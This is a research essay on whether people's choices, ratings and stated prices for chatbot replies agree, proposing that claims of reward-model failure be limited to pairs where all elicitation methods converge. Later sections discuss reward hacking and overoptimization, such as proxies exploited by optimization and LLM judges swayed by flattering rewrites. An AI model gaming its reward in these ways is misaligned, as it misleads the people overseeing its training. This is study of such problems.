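The ratings and the choices also came from different people, 13 workers for each, so disagreement between the formats may partly reflect disagreement between people. Within the choice format, Bansal and colleagues compared a fourth person's answer with the majority of three others, giving a full point for a match and half a point for a tie against a winner. The score was 62.7 percent, and the same rule gives 63.1 percent between the two formats. So one group's ratings matched another group's choices about as well as one chooser matched other choosers.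 Three people's combined answers are less noisy than one person's, so the score between formats should have been somewhat higher than 63.1 percent if format had no effect. Still, we can't conclude from these data that individuals contradict themselves when the format changes.

The formats also tend to disagree on pairs with closer ratings. The ratings differed by 1.58 points on average where both formats had the same winner, and by 1.28 points where the winners differed. One would expect this if noise or a small bias reverses weak preferences more easily than strong ones.

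Some of the workers' comments do point to a real effect of format. One instruction asked for a fill-in-the-blank question about two people, with a long list of rules. Two of three choosers preferred a response that broke most of the rules, one of them because it made a riddle and the other response was boring. Raters, who saw each response alone and checked it against the rules, gave the riddle a 2 and the other response a 4 on a seven-point scale. Bansal and colleagues also had both responses rated side by side on the same scale. The separate and side-by-side ratings implied different orders for 58 percent of 500 pairs, so showing the responses together might matter even when the scale stays the same. Judging whether 58 percent is high would require knowing how often two rounds of separate ratings disagree.

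### The same experts in both formats

A newer study of paintings avoids the problem of different people. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings, with five experts for each of three kinds of painting. Each expert rated 50 paintings from 1 to 5 on composition, coloration and three other qualities. The same expert also compared 612 pairs of those paintings on each quality, with ties allowed. (Zhao and colleagues describe the 60 percent result as coming from the same annotators in both formats, but Bansal and colleagues' appendix reports two separate groups.)

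The experts agreed with one another more when they chose than when they rated. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how similarly several people rank the same items, was 0.795 for choices and 0.697 for ratings. These values correspond to average rank correlations between pairs of experts of about 0.74 and 0.62. Agreement was higher for choices in 14 of the 15 combinations of painting type and quality. Each expert made far more choices than ratings, but agreement was still higher for choices when Zhao and colleagues equalized the number of judgments.

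These figures measure agreement between experts within a format, so they are closer to reliability than to convergent validity. Experts might agree more when choosing between paintings because comparison helps them judge quality, or because a side-by-side display draws their attention to the same feature. The proposal requires checking whether each expert, when comparing two paintings, chose the one that the same expert rated higher. The dataset contains the answers needed for this check.

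Zhao and colleagues instead combine the formats. They use choices to order the paintings and set the scale with fixed points, which are paintings on which the experts' ratings agreed. Combined scores calculated in two ways correlate at 0.995, but both calculations start from the same choices and fixed points, so the correlation resembles Wimsatt's illusory robustness more than agreement between two elicitation methods. Removing the fixed points raised the average difference between the two sets of scores from 0.16 to 0.28 points on the five-point scale.

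### Language models as judges

Developers often use a language model instead of human labelers to judge responses. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested whether irrelevant features distract these judges more when they compare two responses directly or when they score each one alone from 1 to 7. They took pairs of responses from MT-Bench, a standard set of chatbot conversations, and recorded which response a judge favored. Another model then rewrote the losing response to make it more assertive, wordier or more flattering, and the judge evaluated the pair again. On average, the judge switched to the rewritten response about 35 percent of the time in direct comparisons, but only 9 percent of the time when scoring each response alone.

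In a second experiment, the judges had to assess only how well two responses followed the prompt's formatting instructions. Both followed every instruction, so the right answer was a tie.

| Judge | Switched, when choosing | Switched, when scoring | Ties on matched responses, when choosing | Ties on matched responses, when scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.8% | 9.3% | 2.4% | 84.6% |
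| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.8% | 8.8% | 3.2% | 93.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 38.0% | 10.2% | 6.5% | 86.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 32.3% | 8.9% | 7.3% | 88.0% |

The judges hardly ever declared a tie when choosing between responses, even though the instructions allowed it. Tripathi and colleagues conclude that scoring is more robust. That is fair for matched responses, but a judge too coarse to notice real differences would also give many ties and be hard to distract. Scoring is better only if the scores still change when quality does. The MT-Bench result is also limited because nobody established that the rewritten responses were no better than the originals, so a judge that switched its verdict did not necessarily make a mistake.

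The argument from agreement benefits from how differently the two formats respond to tone. If they agreed on every pair before the rewriting, they would disagree on at least 26 percent afterwards, so a researcher who used both would notice many of the cases in which tone decided the choice. A researcher who asked only for choices, even in several wordings, might miss those cases.

Noise is a separate problem. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare the same 29 pairs of responses 50 times each and score every response 50 times. On average, 13.6 percent of a judge's verdicts on a pair differed from its most common verdict on that pair. The rate was zero for about a third of the pairs and 56 percent for one, which is possible because a tie counts as a third outcome. On average, 11 runs were enough for their majority verdict to have a 95 percent chance of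 matching the majority of all 50. But rewording the prompt without changing its meaning changed the majority verdict in a quarter of the cases tested, which more runs of the original prompt would not have revealed.

The judges often picked a winner even though their average scores for the two responses differed by only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other, on a ten-point scale. Yagubyan takes this to mean that a forced choice can exaggerate very small differences. It could also mean that the scale was too coarse. Yagubyan selected good, closely matched responses, which averaged 9.3 and 9.4, so there was little room to score one above the other. If a judge picks the same response 50 times out of 50 and scores both at 9.4, the results from the two formats are not contradictory, but the pair is not convergent either. Yagubyan randomized the order of presentation, but the paper uses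 the label A both for one particular response and for whichever came first, so some judges may have consistently picked a position rather than a response.

All these judges are much weaker than the best models of late 2026, so the exact rates may not hold for those models. In Bansal and colleagues' data, GPT-4's ratings and choices disagreed 50 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for GPT-3.5.

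### Answers without opinions

Formats can also disagree because a labeler had no view in either. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that on several political issues, people's answers to the same question at different times had little to do with each other. Researchers call an answer from someone who has no opinion a non-attitude. People may give one to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Ghafouri and colleagues apply the idea to reward-learning data and sort labelers' responses into four types:

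| Type | What the labeler does | Typical sign | What developers should do | Cases in PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Answers without having a preference | Large swings on content that gives no reason for one | Exclude it or give it less weight | 25 |
| Constructed preference | Forms a view from whatever stands out at the time | Different answers to equivalent questions | Improve the question and interpret with caution | 14 |
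| Measurement artifact | Misunderstands the task or does not read | High marks for obvious failures | Fix the task or screen labelers | 4 |
| Genuine preference | Expresses a real view, perhaps an unsettled one | Similar answers across time and wording | Train on it | 1 |

The counts come from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), for which 1,500 people held conversations with 21 language models. Participants rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a number from 1 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for cases where one person gave the same response, from the same model to the same prompt, scores at least 15 points apart. They found 44, with an average gap of 35 points. They class the labeler's scores of 10, 50 and 100 for a greeting as a non-attitude. Another person gave 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye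 West is a good role model. They call this a constructed preference, since the answer can seem balanced or evasive. The artifacts include a rating of 91 for a response that only repeated the user's words.

Ghafouri and colleagues selected the 44 cases for being inconsistent, so the cases show that large inconsistencies occur, but not how common each type is. The sorting also relied on their judgment of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. They report that all 18 inconsistencies on generic content, such as greetings, were non-attitudes, but this nearly follows from how they defined non-attitudes.

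It is also unclear how many of these cases test stability over time. After the first turn of a PRISM conversation, participants rated two responses from the same model side by side. If the model produced the same text twice, one person could have given it two scores on a single screen. In the first turn, participants saw up to four models' responses together, so a greeting might get a low score because the one beside it was friendlier.

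Estimates of how often labelers are inconsistent depend on which pairs researchers count. Ghafouri and colleagues report that 136 of 683 near-duplicate pairs in PRISM, or 20 percent, had scores at least 15 points apart. In an appendix, they apply the same similarity threshold to a pool of 43,933 pairs and get 55 percent. That rate hardly changes whether they require a similarity of 0.60 or 1.00, which suggests that prompt similarity does not drive it. If the larger pool includes different models' responses to one prompt, many of the gaps may reflect real differences in quality. The same doubt applies to their statement that a typical PRISM labeler gave conflicting scores on 56 percent of similar pairs, since that figure is close to the rate in the larger pool.

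### The harm labels that flipped

In the second dataset, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated how harmful each of 150 prompts was, from 0 to 100. No one rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared each person's scores on seven pairs of similar prompts. They judged three pairs equivalent, including two requests for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor. On the equivalent pairs, a person's two scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 percent of cases, and one labeler gave the reactor prompts 100 and 0. On the other four pairs, where one prompt was meant to be more harmful, people scored the milder prompt more than 15 points higher in 7.9 percent of cases.

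People can disagree about whether two prompts are equivalent. The reactor prompts received average ratings of 79.6 and 64.7, so the labelers as a group treated them differently, either because the wording swayed them or because they saw a difference that the researchers did not. Agreement was much better on an easy case, a pair of prompts about the education of Goldman Sachs executives. Hardly anyone thought these harmful, and only 5 percent of people gave the two prompts scores more than 30 points apart.

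Ghafouri and colleagues then asked whether inconsistent labelers affect the final labels. For each labeler and each theme, such as privacy or child harm, they divided the variance of the labeler's ratings within the theme by the variance in random sets of that labeler's ratings, and treated a high ratio as inconsistency. They repeatedly drew five labelers and called a prompt harmful if most of the five rated it above 50. They report that filtering out the less consistent half of the labelers reversed the majority label for 18.6 percent of prompts.

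Their appendix suggests a smaller number. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the label for 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3 percent), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it for 11. The two counts total 28, or 18.7 percent, so the published figure seems to be the sum of the results of two opposite filters.

Even 11 percent is hard to interpret without a comparison, because using only a random half of the labelers would also change some labels. Such changes are especially likely with these prompts. To study disagreement, Li and colleagues aimed to draw 64 percent of them from the middle of their harm scale, where a few votes can tip the majority.

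The measure of inconsistency is also questionable, because prompts about privacy can be mild or serious, and a labeler who distinguishes between them will have a higher variance than one who rates them all 90. Comparing the variance with the person's other ratings may not fully correct for this. This problem could partly explain why labelers with low ratios rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average, which Ghafouri and colleagues read as evidence that unstable answers tend to be more permissive.

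### Could ordinary noise explain it?

One objection that Ghafouri and colleagues discuss is that better statistical models could account for the inconsistency, for example by estimating how noisy each labeler is. They agree that it is often right to treat a labeler's wavering as a weak preference, but reply that developers should handle it differently when the labeler has no preference and is responding to the wording or presentation order.

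Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the errors would not cancel out in a large dataset, because they lean towards permissive ratings. This argument depends on how good their measure of inconsistency is. They also say that inattention alone does not explain the inconsistencies, which persist among labelers who pass attention checks and do well on clear items. Age, education, politics and similar traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency, so there was no obvious group to screen out.

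They respond to the complaint that testing costs too much with a basic check in which each labeler sees 5 to 8 percent of the items twice. In their example, this adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. They concede that human feedback may become less important as developers turn to other training signals, and that nobody yet knows how common these problems are across datasets or whether filtering labels would produce better reward models.

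None of the checks that Ghafouri and colleagues use compares answers across feedback formats. A labeler who always rated one reply higher but always picked the other would therefore pass every check, and the researchers would classify both answers as genuine.

### What existing datasets can test

No dataset discussed here has choices, ratings, rankings and prices for the same chatbot responses from the same people, collected separately.

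| Dataset | Answers from the same people | Why it cannot settle the question |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Ratings and choices | It covers paintings and has no prices |
| *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* | Choices and hypothetical payments | The payment question builds on the choice |
| Kirk and colleagues | Ratings, stated priorities and reasons | The highest rating determines the choice |
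| Bansal and colleagues | Ratings or choices, not both | Different people used each format |
| Li and colleagues | Ratings | There is only one format |

Participants in PRISM said in advance how much they cared about qualities such as factuality and fluency. After each conversation, they rated how well their favorite response did on these qualities and how much each quality had mattered to their choice. These two sets of ratings correlated strongly with each other, except on safety, but only weakly with what participants had said in advance. Participants gave the two sets of ratings one after the other, about the same response, so memory and a general liking for that response could explain much of the agreement.

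The dataset from *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* has prices from five labelers for more than 25,000 pairs of responses. Naming a price added only about 6 to 10 percent to the time each label took. Labelers priced only the move from the worse response to the better one, so the price measures the strength of a preference whose direction was already set.

The sums labelers offered did well as a measure of strength in a smaller experiment. Labelers judged pairs of responses to three prompts, then said which of two models they would rather have. The models differed only on those prompts. Predictions of the preferred model were right in 90 percent of 401 cases when based on the sums, and in 83 percent when based on the choices between responses alone. In the 48 cases where the two predictions differed, the sums were right 92 percent of the time and the choices 33 percent. (These add up to more than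 100 because either prediction counted as right when a labeler liked the models equally.) The sums therefore contained information that the choices did not, although labelers may also have remembered what they had just offered.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) note in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that ordinary preference datasets typically record the prompt, the responses, the choice and often the time, but do not reliably identify the labeler. Without labeler identities, researchers cannot match a person's choices with the same person's ratings. The datasets also usually lack any record of workload, breaks or what the labeler had seen earlier. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose, as a hypothesis to test, that stressful conditions shift what labelers reward. If someone rated responses in the morning and chose between them after hours of reading distressing material, the effect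 of fatigue could be mistaken for an effect of the feedback format.

### Standing in for willingness to pay

Prices are the hardest of the four formats to collect, partly because few people have thought about what a single chatbot reply is worth to them. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* suggests two alternatives for future work. The first is to give labelers a fixed budget, so that someone with 10 dollars to divide among ten pairs cannot offer 5 dollars for every small improvement. The second is to have users choose between lotteries. If a user prefers an even chance of getting the best or the worst of three replies to getting the middle one for certain, he values the middle reply at less than the average of the other two.

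Researchers could also measure preferences by how long users will wait. Suppose the user with the presentation can have the blunt reply now or the warm one after a delay, and the researcher lengthens the delay until he switches to the blunt one. A switch at 40 seconds gives some indication of how strongly he prefers the warm reply. But the delay could never contradict his choice, because the choice he makes when there is no delay already fixes the order, as in the data on hypothetical payments. To get an independent answer, the researcher should ask about each reply separately, as Lichtenstein and Slovic did with bets. She could ask for the longest he would wait for the warm reply rather than go without, and on another day ask the same about the blunt one.

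The wait should be real. The user could name the longest he would wait for the reply, and a computer would then draw a waiting time at random. If the time is within his limit, he waits and gets the reply. If not, he gets nothing. He has no reason to overstate his limit, since he might then have to wait longer than the reply is worth to him, or to understate it, since he might then lose a reply he would gladly have waited for.

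Two practical problems remain. Labelers who earn an hourly wage lose little by waiting, so the researcher would have to pay them by the task or recruit people who need the replies. Labelers who have read a reply also already have most of what it offers. The researcher could show them only the opening lines and make them wait for the rest, but they would then be valuing what they expect the reply to contain, which may differ from what they would think of the whole reply.

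Asking people to value replies in seconds might introduce its own bias. People who value bets in dollars give more weight to the prize, and people who value replies in seconds might likewise give more weight to reading time. If that made them value long replies less, while side-by-side choices favored long replies, the two methods would have opposite biases, and their agreement would be better evidence of a preference.

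## Limiting claims of proxy failure to convergent pairs

Under the proposal, a critic who says that a reward model has missed a preference must name the person or group, the elicitation methods, and what the developers meant the model to track. On a convergent pair, where every method ranks the two options in the same order, the model gets the preference right if its scores match that order and misses it if they reverse it. For any other pair, whether the model has missed a preference remains undecided, and neither critics nor developers can cite it as a failure or a success in tracking preferences.

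Two numbers summarize the results. The miss rate is the share of convergent pairs that the reward model reverses, and coverage is the share of all tested pairs that are convergent.

### Miss rate and coverage

Suppose a researcher tests a reward model on 1,000 pairs of replies, of which 500 are convergent. The model reverses the preference on 60 of the convergent pairs and contradicts the choice label on 200 of the others.

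| | Pairs | Model contradicts the choice label | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convergent | 500 | 60 | 12% |
| Open | 500 | 200 | 40% |
| All | 1,000 | 260 | 26% |

An ordinary evaluation, which treats the choice label as the truth, would give an error rate of 26 percent, while the restricted rule gives a miss rate of 12 percent at 50 percent coverage. The rate is lower because the rule excludes the open pairs, not because the model is better. The model still contradicts the choice label on 200 open pairs, but the researcher can't tell which of these contradictions are mistakes. If every pair had a real preference behind it, the model could be wrong on anywhere from 60 to 560 of the 1,000 pairs.

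A miss rate is easy to manipulate if it is reported without coverage, the share of pairs on which the methods agree. Each additional method removes some pairs, and the remaining ones tend to be those where one reply is obviously better. A developer who required ten methods, one of them very noisy, might report a miss rate of 2 percent based on only 3 percent of the pairs. Comparisons of two reward models should therefore use the same pairs and methods for both.

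The miss rate also depends on what share of convergent pairs reflect a real preference. In the earlier model with four independent methods, 84 percent did when people had a preference about half of all pairs. If the same share held here, about 80 of the 500 convergent pairs would involve no preference. A reward model whose scores were unrelated to the methods' biases would reverse about 40 of those 80 by chance. That would leave only 20 real misses among 420 real preferences, or about 5 percent. A reward model trained on choices would probably share some of their bias and reverse fewer than 40. Still, false alarms could account for much of a low miss rate, so a critic who reports a low rate should check especially carefully for shared cues.

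### The easy cases

Reward models probably do best where one reply is clearly better, and methods probably agree most often there too. A critic might object that the rule keeps the easy cases and discards the ones worth arguing about. This is a fair objection to the overall miss rate, but the researcher can answer much of it by reporting each kind of pair separately. The same 1,000 pairs might divide like this:

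| Kind of pair | Tested | Convergent | Reversed | Miss rate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reply clearly better | 400 | 340 | 17 | 5% | 85% |
| Different tone or style | 400 | 140 | 35 | 25% | 35% |
| Political neutrality | 200 | 20 | 8 | 40% | 10% |

The overall 12 percent is low mainly because 340 of the 500 convergent pairs have a clearly better reply. If the model missed open pairs of each kind at the same rate as convergent ones, it would be wrong on 20 percent of all 1,000 pairs. That is only a rough guess, because open pairs probably include more weak preferences, which a model can reverse more easily but which matter less.

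The breakdown also shows where there is too little evidence. With 8 misses in 20 convergent pairs about political neutrality, the true miss rate could plausibly be as low as 20 percent or as high as 60 percent. On the other 180 pairs, the researcher has no grounds for saying whether the model got a preference right. A single error rate of 26 percent would have hidden this lack of evidence.

### Why a majority of methods is not enough

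A more lenient rule would count a pair as convergent when most of the methods agree. This would raise coverage, but a three-to-one split among four independent methods is slight evidence against a preference. Majorities can also produce verdicts that no reward model could satisfy. Suppose a user's answers put three replies in these orders:

| Method | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | A | B | C |
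| Rating | B | C | A |
| Willingness to pay | C | A | B |

Two of the three methods put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A. This is the voting paradox that the Marquis de Condorcet described in the eighteenth century, with methods in place of voters. A reward model gives each reply a single number, so its rankings can't form a cycle. Any scores it gave would contradict at least one of the three majorities, so critics could accuse any model of missing a preference.

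Requiring three of the four methods to agree on each pair prevents a cycle among three replies but not among four. If the methods rank the replies ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC, three of them put A above B, three put B above C, three put C above D, and three put D above A.

Requiring unanimity prevents cycles as long as at least one method's order has none. If every method put A above B, B above C and C above A, each method would contain the whole cycle. People's choices sometimes form cycles, but average ratings can't, because each reply has a single number. If a researcher includes such ratings in the set, her convergent pairs will therefore have no cycles.

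### A precedent in welfare economics

Economists have used a similar rule to judge what makes people better off when their choices are inconsistent. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) propose that one option counts as better than another for a person only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. They define an "ancillary condition" as anything that may affect a choice but should not affect how an outside planner evaluates the options, such as the time of the decision, the default or an arbitrary number the person has just seen. The way a researcher asks for a preference fits this definition. Bernheim and Rangel show that their criterion produces no cycles, and that no other criterion can settle more comparisons without sometimes overruling a choice.

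Bernheim and Rangel do not try to resolve the remaining conflicts. Suppose someone picks one option when choosing a day ahead and the other when choosing on the day. Some people would trust the earlier choice because temptation is further away, and others would trust the later one because the person can then appreciate the reward. Bernheim and Rangel think the choices alone cannot show which one to trust. They also allow an analyst to exclude choices made under confusing or manipulative conditions, if there is a reason to do so.

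Bernheim defended this approach in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2016) without assuming that people have true preferences. Bernheim suspects that people construct their preferences. If they reach similar conclusions each time they are asked, this may show only that they weigh things in a similar way. Bernheim still defers to those judgments unless they rest on a misunderstanding. If the lowest price someone would accept for an object varies from $3 to $5 depending on how the decision is presented, Bernheim concludes only that owning it is worth between $3 and $5 to that person.

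A reader who rejects the argument from agreement to existence can therefore still accept the restricted rule. A miss would then mean that the reward model contradicts a judgment the person makes no matter how the researcher asks. This is a weaker complaint than saying the model fails to track an existing preference, but it is serious if the developers wanted the model to follow users' judgments.

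But Bernheim would probably object to giving ratings a veto. In Bernheim's framework, choices come first, and other answers, such as reports of happiness, mainly help predict what well-informed people would choose. On that view, a well-informed choice would settle the verdict even if a rating conflicted with it. The proposal treats the methods equally because reward models learn from ratings as well as choices, and because the evidence on reversals gives no general reason to trust one method over another.

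Another worry is that requiring unanimity rules out too few options. Bouacida and Martin (2017), in *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics*, tested Bernheim and Rangel's criterion on 102 students who chose between payment plans and on ten years of grocery purchases by 1,190 people living alone. They analyzed only people whose choices were inconsistent (53 percent of the students and all of the shoppers) and found that the criterion narrowed each set of options to about 1.3 on average.

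The same study shows why a method that cannot produce cycles is useful. Bernheim and Rangel's guarantee against cycles requires data on choices from every possible set of options. If someone picks A over B, B over C and C over A, a choice among all three would break the cycle. Picking A, for example, would show that the person sometimes chooses A when C is available. The criterion was free of cycles for only 79 percent of the shoppers, who, unlike the students, had not chosen from every set.

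These results are encouraging, but both datasets contain only choices, and agreement between choosing, rating and pricing is harder to get. In Bansal and colleagues' human data, ratings and choices favored the same response on only 27 percent of pairs. Finer scales and repeated questions would probably raise coverage, but coverage could still be well below half.

### Two reward models and two verdicts

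Bansal and colleagues also trained a reward model on each format, using labels from GPT-3.5 Turbo because they had too few from people. Alpaca-7B wrote 64 responses to each of 553 new instructions, and the researchers kept the one each reward model scored highest. They then compared these responses with ones from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

When people judged by choosing, randomly picked Alpaca responses won 33.9 percent of the comparisons. Selection by the rating-trained reward model raised this to 39.2 percent, and selection by the choice-trained one raised it to 45.1 percent. People also judged the responses by rating them. These are the gains over random picks, in percentage points:

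| Reward model trained on | Gain, judged by choice | Gain, judged by rating |
|---|---|---|
| Choices | 11.2 | 4.3 |
| Ratings | 5.3 | 5.0 |

Someone who evaluated the results only by choices would have concluded that ratings produce a much worse proxy. The rating-trained model comes out slightly ahead when judged by ratings. Because the two methods disagree, the claim that the rating-trained model is the worse proxy remains open under the rule.

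The results from the two methods do not clearly contradict each other either. If people judged each instruction once and the win rates were independent, a difference of less than about 6 points could easily be chance. The threshold may be lower because both reward models selected responses to the same instructions. The 0.7-point lead under ratings is almost certainly too small to mean anything, while the 5.9-point lead under choices is close to the threshold. So the ratings neither confirm the result from choices nor support the opposite conclusion. All four gains are positive, which suggests that both reward models helped.

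Bansal and colleagues found the same pattern when they converted the ratings into pairs before training, so the way they trained on ratings does not explain it. The pattern also appeared when GPT-3.5 judged the responses, but this is weaker support because GPT-3.5 had also supplied the training labels. A better test would have the same people choose between the two selected responses to each instruction and also rate each response separately. The researcher could then count how many of the 553 pairs converge and check which reward model selected the better response in each of those.

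### Definitions that assume a true reward

Most formal definitions of proxy failure compare the proxy with a true reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, consider policies, which are complete ways of behaving, and write $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ for the total reward that policy $\pi$ can expect under two reward functions. They call the two functions hackable if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

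$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

One function is meant to be the true reward and the other the proxy, but the definition is symmetric and does not require either function to be true. A critic can therefore replace the true reward with the ordering that all the methods agree on.

In Skalse and colleagues' example, a robot can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which gives eight plans and 28 pairs of plans. Suppose the owner's choices imply that the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, while the owner's prices imply 1, 1.5 and 3. The two methods rank only one pair differently. Cleaning the attic and bedroom is better than cleaning just the kitchen according to the choices (2.5 against 2), but worse according to the prices (2.5 against 3). The other 27 pairs are convergent, so coverage is 96 percent.

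A proxy that values every room at 1 would reverse the price ordering of only one pair, the one on which the methods disagree. This proxy would be hackable under Skalse and colleagues' definition if prices were the true reward, but it has no misses under the restricted rule. A proxy that rewards only the attic reverses 5 of the 27 convergent pairs, a miss rate of 19 percent, and scores another 12 as ties. For example, it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, although both methods favor the bedroom and kitchen by a wide margin.

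Skalse and colleagues also prove that if a robot can choose its actions at random, with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two functions ranks all policies equally. By this standard, almost any learned reward is hackable. They concede that the definition is arguably too strict, since a single reversed pair makes a proxy hackable, and suggest counting reversed policies instead, which is the kind of count the miss rate provides.

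The restricted rule is less strict when methods differ. Suppose a proxy's score is a weighted average of the scores that the methods imply, with positive weights. If every method scores one policy higher than another, the average does too, so the proxy never fails under this rule. Values of 1, 1.5 and 2.5 for the three rooms would pass, and so would many others. The rule gives developers no basis for choosing among these proxies, because they rank policies differently only where the methods also disagree.

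Experiments on over-optimization usually create a true reward artificially. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let a large "gold" reward model play the part of people. It labeled pairs of responses, and the researchers trained smaller proxy models on the labels. They then selected the response with the highest proxy score from up to 60,000 candidates and checked its gold score, which followed the formula

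$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here $d$ measures how far the selected responses have moved from the original model's typical output, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. The gold score rises until $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and then falls, and at twice that distance the gain is gone. This measures proxy failure precisely only because the gold model gives every response a definite score.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that labels may not match what people want and that their experiment leaves this problem out. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) make the same simplification in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They write that human preferences are encoded in a gold reward that nobody observes, and use a 70-billion-parameter model in its place. Such experiments show how a proxy departs from a consistent judge, but they can't show whether people are consistent enough to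 serve as that judge.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use a weaker definition, in which a proxy only has to correlate with the true reward on the behavior of some base policy, such as the chatbot before optimization. Reward hacking occurs if optimizing the proxy leaves the true reward lower than under the base policy. In one of their examples, self-driving cars rewarded for raising the average speed of traffic learn to block the on-ramps so that cars already on the highway can go faster. In their chatbot experiment, unrestrained optimization cut the true reward from 16.4 to 9.2.

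The "true" reward in that experiment was another reward model. Laidlaw and colleagues decided against training a chatbot on it directly because they found that it could be hacked too, given enough optimization. To call a reward hackable after defining it as true, they must have had some further standard in mind. They may have judged the resulting text so bad that people wouldn't favor it however they were reasonably asked. If so, they were already relying on something like convergence.

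Their comparison with a base policy fits the restricted rule well. A researcher could show people the chatbot's responses from before and after optimization and use each elicitation method to find out which they prefer. If people preferred the earlier responses under every method, critics could say that optimizing the proxy had made the chatbot worse, without claiming to know anyone's true reward.

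Some definitions of proxy failure depend on more than how options are ranked. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking (2026)* defines reward hacking as the proxy greatly overestimating the true reward of an action. A reward model trained on choices has no natural zero, so adding 10 to all its scores would make it overestimate everything without changing any ranking. To apply this definition, a critic would have to put people's answers and the model's scores on the same scale, then show that the elicitation methods agree on the strength of preferences as well as their direction.

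### Acting while the verdict is open

A critic can leave a verdict open, but an AI system often has to act in the meantime. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) studies an agent that has learned two conflicting rewards. In its example, Alice says she wants avocado toast but nearly always chooses cake. She may have praised the toast to impress her friends, or she may want to eat healthily and give in to temptation. The usual statistical method of multiplying the evidence from both sources works badly here, because every possible reward is very unlikely according to at least one of them. The researchers prefer to have the agent remain uncertain about Alice's true reward for now.

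They want the agent to follow the two sources where both lead to the same behavior, and to keep its options open where they conflict. In their simulated kitchen, cake and toast both start with dough, so the agent should make the dough and then stop until it knows more. In another example, Alice says she wants the shortest flight but has usually booked cheap ones. The four available flights cost $1, $2, $6 and $9 and take 9, 5, 2 and 1 hours, respectively. Her statement and her past bookings rank the flights in opposite orders, so none of the six pairs is convergent, and the agent should ask Alice before booking.

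For open pairs, developers could have the chatbot ask the panicking user whether he wants reassurance or blunt advice, or have it begin with the practical step that both replies recommend. They could also have the reward model give the two replies similar scores, so that further training does not push the chatbot strongly towards either.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues also recognize that two sources may agree on something undesirable. Suppose one source strongly rewards cake, the other strongly rewards toast, and both slightly reward pasta, which requires flour that has not yet become dough. An agent that trusts the sources' overall recommendations will make dough, because neither source would lead it to make pasta. A more cautious agent will save the flour in case both strong rewards are mistaken. The researchers propose a version of their method for each approach but find that no version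 has all the properties they want. An agent that relies more on agreement has less protection when both sources are wrong, and critics who use convergent pairs face the same trade-off.

### Failures that do not depend on preferences

The rule might seem to let developers dismiss any complaint about a reply by saying that the methods disagree and nobody can prove that the reward model missed a preference.

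Many complaints about reward models don't depend on preferences, though. If a chatbot gives the wrong dose of a medicine, the reply is false whatever users think of it. If a user asks for 100 words and gets 400, the chatbot has broken an instruction. If a reply helps someone injure another person, the injury is enough reason to object. When a reward model scores such replies highly, critics can check facts, instructions or consequences to show that it has failed. They need convergent pairs only to claim that the model got people's preferences wrong.

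The rule also limits what developers can claim. In the example with 1,000 pairs, the reward model matches the choice label 74 percent of the time, and a developer might advertise this as the rate at which it predicts what people prefer. Under the rule, the developer can claim success only on the 440 convergent pairs that the model ranks correctly. The 300 matches on open pairs show that the model predicts choices, which may be useful, but they are not evidence that it tracks a preference that exists independently of the elicitation method.

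To stop developers from abusing the rule by adding noisy methods, someone without a stake in the result should choose the methods and publish the list before anyone sees the reward model's scores. Low coverage would then itself be a finding. If people's answers about political neutrality depend mostly on the format, a developer who trains on one format has made a decision about neutrality and should have to defend it on other grounds.

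### Outputs that optimization produces

More seriously, researchers usually test agreement on ordinary outputs, while optimization produces unusual ones. Gao and colleagues, for instance, have seen optimized models write very long answers even when a short one would be preferable. A miss rate of 12 percent on the original pairs is weak evidence of the miss rate on such answers.

Even without such a shift, selecting for high scores also selects for errors. Suppose a proxy's score is true quality plus random error, both follow a bell curve, and the errors vary as much as the quality does. Gao and colleagues' formula then implies that only half of any apparent gain is real, so a response that scores 4 points above average is, on average, 2 points better than the average response. The best-scoring response out of 64 is therefore more likely to have an inflated score than a response picked at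 random.

The researcher therefore has to repeat all the methods on optimized replies. She could compare replies from before and after optimization, and report the miss rate and coverage at several stages of training. Coverage might fall if the optimized replies are so strange that people have no settled view of them, or rise if the replies are so bad that people reject them under every method.

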